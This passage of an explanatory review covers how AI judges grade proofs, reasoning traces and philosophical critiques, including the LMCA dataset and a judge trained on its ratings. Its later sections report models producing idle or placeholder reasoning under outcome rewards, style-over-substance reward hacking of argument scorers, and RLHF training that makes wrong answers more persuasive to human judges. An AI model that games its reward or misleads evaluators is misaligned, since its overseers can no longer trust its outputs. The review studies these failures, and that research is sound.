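Three later studies compared a wider range of judge models with experts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested pass/fail decisions, counting a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

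| Study | What the judge gets besides the problem and proof | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | Nothing | 44.3% to 54.0% correct among four classes |
| Naik and colleagues | Nothing | 76.6% to 87.7% balanced accuracy |
| Grayzel | A reference solution | Kappa of 0.57 to 0.72 on pass/fail |
| Ospanov and colleagues | A reference solution and marking scheme | Weighted kappa below 0.70 |
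| Ospanov and colleagues | Nothing | Weighted kappa of 0.53 at most |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Like kappa, it gives no advantage to a judge that fails every proof, even though such a judge would agree with the experts on 71.5% of Grayzel's validation sample.

Cheap judges did as well as expensive ones on Grayzel's task. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had a kappa of 0.72 and cost 32 cents for 200 proofs, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.68 and cost $32.45. Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs. When all three had to pass a proof, experts agreed with 85.5% of the passes, and the judges found 77.7% of the proofs that experts had passed. With a majority vote, those figures were 74.4% and 91.2%. Grayzel warns that agreement with human grades doesn't certify a proof.

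The errors that Ospanov and colleagues planted were probably harder to spot because the surrounding text came from a sound solution. Three of the four models in their most detailed comparison gave grades that were 1.4 to 2.2 points too high on average, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts. The researchers got better results by having a model write a defence of each possible grade and then judge which defence was fairest, making more model calls for the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. They also tried using two process reward models to choose the best of the 16 attempts, but these beat the majority vote in only two of eight comparisons, once by just 0.01. Their developers had built them to score solutions, not critiques.

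Naik and colleagues studied why judges accept flawed proofs. Sometimes GPT-OSS-120B repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it filled in a missing argument without mentioning the gap, much as systems that reconstruct arguments can repair them before scoring. One prompt made use of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. A set of 12 prompts together caught 137 of 140 known errors, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. But the prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the researchers built a second set in which a proof passes with eight votes out of 12. This set raised the accuracy of smaller models by up to nine points.

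None of the judges named here is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may well do better. The experts' grades are also somewhat uncertain. Ospanov and colleagues' two annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.76 and were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. This is a problem for step scoring because training a verifier to locate errors requires labels on which experts agree less.

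How much a proof may leave out also depends on who reads it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, has two rubrics, one of which allows unstated steps that a specialist would find trivial. Two graders can therefore agree about every line of a proof and still give it different marks.

### What a Lean check settles

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel tests every inference against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. The proof's style doesn't affect the result, and readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it.

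Like the solvers that certify reconstructed arguments, Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a translator means to write the assumption "x is greater than 1 or less than 0" but writes "and" instead of "or". Lean will accept a proof that x equals 7, since no number meets the assumption and anything follows from a contradiction. Definitions can cause subtler mistakes. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. A proof can also rest on an axiom that the author added. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but a person has to decide whether the statement and definitions match the original question.

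A Lean proof does not show that an earlier proof in English was complete, because the translator may have filled gaps in the original. A failed translation is also weak evidence of an error, because Naik and colleagues note that current methods still struggle with the breadth and ambiguity of ordinary proofs. Grayzel expects people and models to keep grading most proofs in natural language until formal checking covers much more of research mathematics.

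### Comparing traces that reach the same answer

Most reasoning traces are looser than proofs, and several studies from 2026 score them with rubrics. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had GPT-4o-mini rate traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (here meaning internal consistency without hidden shortcuts), coherence, utility and factuality. The score for a trace is the average of the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

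score = ¼ × Σ (rating − 1) / 4

This average can hide a bad rating, just as an average over steps can hide a bad step. A trace with a 1 for factuality and 5s for everything else still scores 0.75. The other three ratings correlate with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, so all three measure nearly the same quality.

The researchers sampled 16 traces per problem and kept the 10% in which the model was most confident, measured by the probabilities of its least likely words. They argue that deployed systems tend to show people the confident answers. Two models that each solved 63.6% of problems on a mathematics test differed by 16.5 points out of 100 when scored on the traces that were kept. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those of ten human annotators on 500 samples.

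That is a respectable figure, but GPT-4o-mini was given the correct answer along with the trace. As Yeadon and colleagues found with physics solutions, judges given the answer may compare answers instead of checking the reasoning. The correlation between the rubric scores and those of a process reward model was also only 0.15 before Pathak and colleagues filtered the traces by confidence, and 0.78 afterward. They conclude that the filter matters more than the choice of scorer. The correlation of 0.15 also means that the two scorers can't both be good measures of the same quality on unfiltered traces.

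Another way to separate reasoning from answers is to compare only traces that reach the correct answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for science and mathematics problems in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. A language model linked each step to the earlier steps it continued, turning the trace into a graph with branches for dead ends and checks. A judge model then compared two traces in outline and along the main path to the answer. This handles abandoned mistakes better than taking the minimum score over all steps, because dead ends don't lie on the main path. The researchers had each pair judged in both orders, kept only consistent verdicts, and trained a reward model on about 103,000 pairs.

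The criteria cover effectiveness, such as valid steps and a coherent structure, and efficiency, such as avoiding needless branches and repetition. A step loses efficiency marks for unnecessary hedging or redundant wording, which are surface features. The judge combines all the criteria into one preference, so a trace may be preferred because its reasoning is better or because it is tidier.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, October 2026) compared different signals for selecting one response from each set of correct responses by two small models. A blinded judge scored the reasoning in the selected responses for validity, sufficiency, consistency, and relevance without redundancy. Selecting by the model's confidence beat random selection more often than it lost, by 13.2 percentage points for one model and 11.7 for the other. Selecting by how the model's uncertainty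 varied along the response lost more often than it won, by 7.7 and 0.5 points. Compared with confidence, this second signal chose reasoning that was less repetitive but weaker on most of the other criteria. A single total score would hide this trade-off, and a scorer that rewards concision would favor the weaker reasoning. The differences are modest, since more than half of the comparisons with random selection were ties.

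### Correct answers with idle reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers and hope that better reasoning will follow. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. They used two measures:

- *Causal importance*: The researchers cut the trace short at every point, force an answer, and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. If it hardly moves, the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.
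- *Sufficiency*: They remove the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

In the main experiment, which used a model with three billion parameters, causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. By the end of its training on one puzzle, a different small model was writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, instead of its reasoning.

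The decline didn't occur on hard competition mathematics, where accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that training improves a model's reasoning when the model can't learn the task without it. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the reasoning or that it affects the answer.

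Neither measure shows that the reasoning is good. Sufficiency means only that a reader can recover the answer from the trace, so a clear derivation from a false premise counts as sufficient. This is a much weaker requirement than local sufficiency in argumentation theory. Both measures also tend to be higher for longer traces, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.59 for the smallest model, so an evaluator would need to control for length.

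Yu and colleagues also used a short rubric, with GPT-4o-mini recording whether each trace had concrete intermediate steps, explicit calculations and "lexically rich reasoning wording". The third trait is a surface feature, like the long, rare words that e-rater rewarded. When they added a reward for causal importance or sufficiency, concrete steps and calculations became more common, but the wording was less rich than after training on expert examples. A total over the three traits would have counted the plainer wording as a loss of quality.

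### Beyond mathematics

Scientific work has steps that nobody can check with algebra, such as deciding what to test next. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents on tasks from eight areas, including identifying unknown chemicals and running molecular simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked steps that depended on each other. The researchers then searched the resulting graphs for patterns that indicate good or bad scientific practice.

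In 68% of the traces, an agent gathered evidence and went on without using it. In 71%, agents never updated a belief, and in 26% they revised one because of contrary evidence. Only 7% contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis. Scoring only the final result would not have revealed these patterns.

Experts checked the labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given to 25 traces. They agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7%. The study corrects the first figure for chance and gets 0.853, but it assumes chance agreement is always one half. That is too low for very common or very rare labels, so the corrected figure may overstate the experts' agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models studied, so it labelled some of its own traces.

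Agents left evidence unused more often in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (60%). Some of the routine cases may be harmless, since an expected result may need no comment. The patterns also show whether an agent responded to its evidence, but not whether it drew the right conclusion.

Programs can still check many individual steps outside mathematics. They can redo the arithmetic in the chatbot's estimate of prevented injuries and compare the injury counts with official records. But the estimate depends on step 3, which is defeasible, and a verifier without information about the rebuilt junctions has little basis for flagging it.

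Step checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. Suppose the chatbot changed step 3 to "The lower limit probably contributed to the fall" and concluded only that a lower limit would probably prevent some injuries. Every step could then pass, although the trace would still omit the junctions and longer journeys. Proof graders can catch omissions because a marking scheme lists what the proof has to contain. Ospanov and colleagues point out that such schemes and reference solutions are missing for most real applications, including peer review of new theorems and open-ended scientific work. For the speed limit, someone would first have to list the objections that a good answer must address, and supporters and opponents of the lower limit might list different ones.

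## Judging arguments on questions that have no checkable answer

Supporters and opponents of a lower speed limit may disagree about which objections a good answer has to address but still agree on how good a particular objection is. If the chatbot relies on the fall in injuries in the next town, both sides can see that the rebuilt junctions seriously weaken its argument, while a complaint about the mayor doesn't. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this idea to build a test of whether judge models rate objections the way experts do. They later named the test LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation).

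The test is meant for what the researchers call *conceptual* questions, such as whether humans have free will. Nobody can realistically check the answers to these questions, and there is no widely accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because experiments could settle it. Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, a mathematician can prove that several requirements for a voting system contradict each other, but a proof can't establish that those requirements capture what we mean by fairness.

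The main example is utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. One critic might object that it clashes with our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one, and another that it has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central, that the second is easier to make rigorous, and that the second hardly matters if the author was only discussing finite cases. Because an objection's relevance depends on what the author wrote, LMCA pairs every objection, or *critique*, with the text it criticises, the *position*.

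As evidence for this premise, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This shows some agreement about which arguments matter, but not about how strong they are. Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. They hope that models with this skill will help reduce the risks of advanced AI, but williawa (2026) objects in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that current models are safe in large part because they are weak at such reasoning.

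### Seven ratings for a critique

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- *Centrality*: how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true.
- *Clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means.
- *Dead weight*: how much of the text adds nothing to the critique's case.
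- *Single issue*: whether the critique keeps to one point.
- *Overall*: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Several of the rubric's rules reduce the influence of surface features. A critique gets the same strength rating whether it says a claim "may not hold" or calls it wrong, as long as the reasons are the same. A dense but rigorous proof can get full marks for clarity, even if it is hard to follow at first. Remarks about the position's emotional tone usually count as dead weight. An appeal to authority such as "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 for strength unless the critic also gives a reason. Insight and good writing can still lift a middling critique's overall rating from 0.5 to about 0.6.

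Centrality and strength roughly measure how much a critique should reduce the belief of a reader who found the position compelling. Suppose a critic attacks the chatbot's claim that the two towns have similar streets. If the argument would lose 80% of its force without that claim, centrality is 0.8. If the critic's evidence makes the claim half as believable, strength is 0.5. Their product is 0.4, so the critique removes 40% of the argument's force. The product describes one critique considered alone, so two critiques with products of 0.5 don't add up to a refutation if they make the same point.

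Cooper and colleagues score models only on the product of strength and centrality, because raters can often divide the credit between the two in more than one way. Suppose a critic of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, argues that it fails an extremely important criterion. It does fail the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. One rater takes the critic's target to be the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria. That claim is central, but the critique barely weakens it, so the rater might give 1.0 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another rater takes the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this one criterion, and gives 0.1 for centrality and 1.0 for strength. Both products are 0.1, so the raters agree about how much the critique matters.

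### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset claims to refute them with this argument:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. On this view, both premises are factual, because the first is about what someone believes and the second is about whether those beliefs are true.

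One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But the word appears only in a report of a belief, so premise 1 implies nothing about Bertie's duties, just as "Aunt Dahlia believes the moon is made of cheese" implies nothing about what the moon is made of. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

Another critique puts the "ought" in premise 2. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a moral claim, so the argument already had a moral premise. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Only one of the two critiques blames the right premise, although they open almost identically, attack the same central claim and both received 1 for centrality from all three experts.

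Claude Opus 4, one of the leading models at the time, gave the first critique 0.9 overall. The critique fails because premise 1 describes a belief. The model described the premise correctly in its explanation, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. It may have recognised a familiar objection without checking that the objection applied to this argument.

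This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, and its ratings were usually closer. But Cooper and colleagues consider this kind of failure fairly typical: a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. Putting rated examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures.

### Scoring the judge

The researchers' first measure, the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, compares two critiques of the same position. Suppose an expert rates critique i above critique j, with overall ratings eᵢ and eⱼ. The model's loss on that pair is:

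- 0 if it also rates i higher
- (eᵢ − eⱼ) / 2 if it rates them equally
- eᵢ − eⱼ if it rates j higher

The researchers average the losses over the pairs for each position, then over the positions. If an expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses their order gets a loss of only 0.02, which is reasonable since such a small difference may be noise. Reversing the Aunt Dahlia critiques, which Emery Cooper rated 0 and 1, gives the full loss of 1.

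Because this measure uses only the order of the model's ratings, it can miss serious errors. If Opus 4 had given the good Aunt Dahlia critique 0.95, it would have lost nothing on the pair despite giving the worthless one 0.9. A second measure therefore compares the ratings themselves. With d for the absolute difference between the model's and the expert's ratings, it is:

loss = 0.5 d(overall) + 0.2 d(strength × centrality) + 0.1 d(correctness) + 0.1 d(clarity) + 0.05 d(dead weight) + 0.05 d(single issue)

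If the expert's clarity rating is below 0.5, the loss is the average of the differences in the clarity and overall ratings, because the expert couldn't reliably judge the rest. On the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and matched her on everything else. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, compared with an average of 0.242 over the whole dataset.

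Measures like this one depend on both how a model uses the scale and how well it understands the critiques. A weak judge can do quite well by giving every critique a middling score. When the researchers tried scoring models by squared error on the overall ratings, only a few leading models beat a judge that always gives the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

On the pairwise measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest error in 2025, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings lose half of each gap on average, so the average gap between two critiques must have been about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore got roughly 23% of the comparisons wrong, weighted by the size of the gap. Newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. Two of the smallest did no better than random.

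Extended thinking, in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before its reply, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of similar models with and without it. The thinking version did better in six pairs and worse in three, and one pair tied. The largest difference was 0.015, while the margin of error for a single model was typically about 0.02. The researchers' best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. However, the prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the models without extended thinking also did some reasoning, and the comparison doesn't show that a judge can do without it.

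### How far the experts agree

To find out how well people agree, four researchers rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth rated the first 43 critiques, and a sixth rated the first 23. They worked independently at first, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique or the position, never just because a colleague disagreed.

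The table shows how far the ratings were from the experts' average after discussion, using the second measure. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six experts rated |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

On the full set, GPT-5's ratings were further from the final average than any expert's were before the discussion. On the smaller set, they were about as far from it as the furthest expert's first ratings, though the margins of error there are wide.

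The comparison favours the experts, because each expert's own ratings are part of the final average and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion. A fairer test compares both with the first ratings of someone who worked alone. On 209 critiques that both had rated, Caspar Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other experts had losses of 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. The experts were still clearly ahead in 2025, but not by a wide margin.

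Most of the large disagreements in the 52-critique test came from different readings of the texts or different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. After discussion, nearly all of them shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large.

In the first case, the experts read a text differently, and each side continued to find the other's reading implausible.

The second critique concerned the position that lack of money doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four experts rated the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall. Its strength depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and Cooper and colleagues note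 that people's intuitions about such examples often correlate with their views of the conclusion. The premise behind LMCA is weakest for critiques of this kind.

The third involved a proposal that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The experts disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have considered this objection. A longer position text that addressed the right to choose would probably have removed much of this disagreement.

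The experts largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This directly supports the premise, but it is only one case. The test also didn't measure how much the experts disagreed about the positions themselves, so it can't show that critiques are easier to agree on than conclusions. A stronger test would recruit, say, committed utilitarians and committed opponents of utilitarianism, and check whether ratings of the same critiques differ more between the two groups than within them.

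### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, the LMCA dataset had grown from 951 critiques to 1,461, with 2,140 ratings and 560 positions. That month, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, into a single score. LMCA counts for 60% of the index, and the other two count for 20% each.

The LMCA score is also calculated differently now. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it is 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, so it can't be compared with the error figures from 2025. Because the new score is a correlation, it doesn't change if a model rates every critique too high by the same amount. It is calculated across all the critiques together, whereas the pairwise measure compares only critiques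 of the same position.

Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. If this ceiling follows the same formula as the one for the Dagstuhl experts, a correlation of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.72, compared with the Dagstuhl experts' alpha of 0.44 on overall quality. LMCA's raters had a much more detailed rubric and spent 5 to 15 minutes on even a short critique, which probably helped them agree. Their task may also have been easier, since the dataset contains both complete refutations and many nearly worthless critiques.

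ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) needs no expert ratings. It asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or preferences and checks whether the answers fit together. For example, two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Let A be the claim that a lower speed limit would reduce injuries in the councillor's town, and B the claim that it would hurt local shops. If one copy of the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and another gives "A and B" 0.7, at least one of them is wrong, because "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. The tester can see this without knowing anything about traffic or shops. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The researchers approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index.

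Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that we shouldn't trust the model's reasoning about them by default. Consistency is necessary for good reasoning in the sense that contradictory probabilities can't all be right, although a small violation may only mean that the model's answers vary a little between runs. But it is far from sufficient, because a model can be consistently wrong and still get a perfect score. A model that gives 0.05 to A and 0.02 to "A and B" satisfies the constraint that "A and B" can't be more probable than A, however strong the evidence for A. So does a model that answers 0.5 to everything, which also satisfies the constraint that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1.

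DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) contributes 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which, for instance, someone has accurately predicted what the model will do, or the model interacts with near-copies of itself. These questions have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Epoch AI puts the score for random guessing at 40%. The researchers leave out another 130 questions about models' attitudes to decision theory because those have no objectively correct answers.

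The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100. Its estimated ceiling comes from the ceilings of its parts:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The other two tests contribute at most 40 points, so its LMCA score must have been at least 56. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. DTBench is already nearly saturated, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of its questions correctly.

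Other researchers have started to use LMCA. The evaluation organisation METR included it in preliminary tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of the model's safety documentation. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues used it to look for side effects of training models to avoid risky gambles.

### A judge trained on the experts' ratings

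Researchers can also use the ratings to train a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The model is given a position and a critique, and outputs a rating as a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning first. The researchers then average the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the rating is 7.5. This method produces the same rating every time and doesn't require generating several reasoning traces.

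Training moves these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so a near miss is penalised less than a wild one. If the researchers had trained only the average of the model's predicted ratings to match the expert's, the model could have learned to produce a middling rating by splitting its probability between two extremes. The experts only have to supply ratings, which are much easier to produce than examples of good reasoning.

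Before training, Qwen's pairwise error was 0.108 when it answered at once and 0.100 when it reasoned first, so skipping the reasoning raised the error only slightly. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the error was 0.065 when it answered at once and 0.050 when it reasoned first. This was a small test, but it suggests that reasoning can help a stronger judge.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. Training reduced the error on the test critiques every time and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. They later trained four times as long on one of the five splits, using only 262 critiques. The test error on that split was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after the usual training, and 0.053 after the longer training.

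Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. For one split, the next table covers the test critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Very weak critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

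The percentages for the untrained model correspond to about 17 critiques by models and four by people. The difference is probably too large to be chance alone, though it comes from a single split. The averages are at least as informative, because they show that the untrained model overrated weak critiques whoever had written them. It gave those by people an average of 0.62, when the experts had given them 0.1 at most, and it scored those by models only 0.10 higher.

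The pairwise error is better evidence than the drop to 0% that the judge got better at telling good critiques from bad. Most critiques in LMCA have low ratings, so training on them could have caused the drop simply by making the judge stricter. Uniform strictness doesn't affect the pairwise error.

One possible reason for the gap between 29% and 10% is that the untrained model rated critiques higher for the fluent, confident style of model-written text. Another is the way the critiques were selected. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues had models write a large number of critiques, which their best judge models then rated. They picked from the critiques on which the judges disagreed and added some that the judges had rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. The weak model-written critiques in LMCA therefore include an unusual number that at least one judge had overrated. The selection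 wasn't aimed at Qwen 3.6-27B, but a different model may well overrate the same critiques. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

To test whether the judge relied on wording, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one and gave each critique nearly the same rating as before, so training had not merely taught it to recognise phrases from the training set. The untrained model's ratings were almost as stable, so the exact wording can't explain much of why its ratings were generous either.

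But a paraphrase may preserve a critique's length, the order of its points and its confident tone, and it should always preserve the kind of objection the critic makes. The rubric's example of dead weight is a complaint that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue", without naming any. A judge could learn to mark down such complaints in any wording, and would usually be right, without learning to follow a specific but mistaken argument. The critique that blames Aunt Dahlia's first premise is specific, brief and wrong. Many pairs of critiques matched in style and length, like the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, would test the judge's grasp of content much better than paraphrases.

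Translating the critiques into Mandarin changes every word but keeps the kind of objection the same. In two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse on the translations than the untrained one. Longer training seems to help here too. In the split where the researchers tried it, the error on the translations fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055. The researchers see such judges as a step towards reward models for conceptual reasoning, and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

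### One main rater and visible differences in style

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have more than one rating, and over half were rated by a single person. A model with a high LMCA score has therefore largely matched one expert's judgments, and a judge trained on the ratings has largely learned to reproduce those judgments.

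Cooper's ratings improved when she checked them. In the 52-critique test, her first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. She then checked them before seeing other people's ratings, which reduced the distance to 0.077, so she was able to correct more than a third of it herself. She had access to judge models' ratings during this check, but felt that they helped much less than looking again.

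Elsewhere in the dataset, Cooper rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest judge models. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it misses those that she and the models share. It could also make the models look slightly better than they are, since any correction is likely to bring her rating closer to theirs.

Having more raters would help less if they all came from the same circle. All six raters used the same rubric, four of them co-wrote the 2025 paper, and the positions lean towards subjects such as decision theory and AI safety. If the group shares a blind spot about decision theory, high agreement will hide it. Some positions rest entirely on a disputed view, such as that God exists, and a critique may do little more than dispute that view. The raters then have to take a side on it, something LMCA was designed to avoid. Cooper and colleagues found that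 this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation, but they accept that other raters might have produced different results.

The researchers also acknowledge that good and bad critiques in the dataset differ in style. Critiques by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. They suspect that a judge could score well just by noticing such differences. The experts weren't shown where a critique came from, but they could often tell when a model had written it, so any prejudice against such text could have influenced their ratings.

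A program that uses only length and style, like the character count on GAQCorpus, would show how high a score a judge could get without following any argument. Testing judges separately on the human-written critiques would remove the most obvious cue, but not the difference between the researchers' own long critiques and everyone else's. To address that, the researchers would also need to write some bad critiques with as much care as the good ones.

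## What happens when argument quality is used as a training reward

Judges such as the one fine-tuned on LMCA's ratings could also supply a training reward. Unlike using a judge's scores to rank existing answers, training on them changes what the model writes. The model's answers drift towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text on which nobody has tested the judge.

### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

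Suppose an assessor scores the chatbot's answers like this:

score = 0.6 × substance + 0.8 × style

Suppose also that substance and style are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then also has a standard deviation of 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Its correlation with substance is 0.6, about as high as fine-tuned encoders' correlations with human ratings.

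The chatbot now writes 16 answers for the councillor and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 16 such scores is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept answer's expected substance is 0.6 × 1.766 ≈ 1.06 standard deviations above the mean and its expected style is 0.8 × 1.766 ≈ 1.41 above. Style improves more than substance, but the councillor still gets a much better argument than a random answer would provide.

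The result changes if better style costs substance. In a short reply, a rousing opening takes up words that could have gone to the rebuilt junctions, and an honest "probably" makes the text sound less sure of itself. If substance and style have a correlation of r across the chatbot's answers, the winner's expected substance is:

1.766 × (0.6 + 0.8r) / √(1 + 0.96r)

| Correlation between substance and style | Score's correlation with substance | Gain in substance | Gain in style |
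|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |
| −0.9 | −0.33 | −0.57 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the assessor picks arguments that are worse than average, even though every row uses the same scoring formula. The first row resembles the human-written texts on which researchers usually test assessors, where substance and style tend to go together. An assessor could therefore reach a correlation of 0.82 in testing and still do harm when it selects among a model's answers.

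Training also searches much further than a single choice among 16, because it repeats the selection for hundreds or thousands of steps, each starting from the model the previous steps produced. A change that adds one unit of style and removes one unit of substance raises this score by 0.2, so training will keep making such changes. The score rises as long as each added unit of style removes less than 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 units of substance. Style may also be easier to learn, because the chatbot can pick up a confident tone that works in every answer, but it can't learn what the next town did to its junctions by practising.

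### Rewarding human approval

Developers met this problem with human judges before automatic ones. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained to predict people's choices. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training also makes wrong answers more convincing. One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

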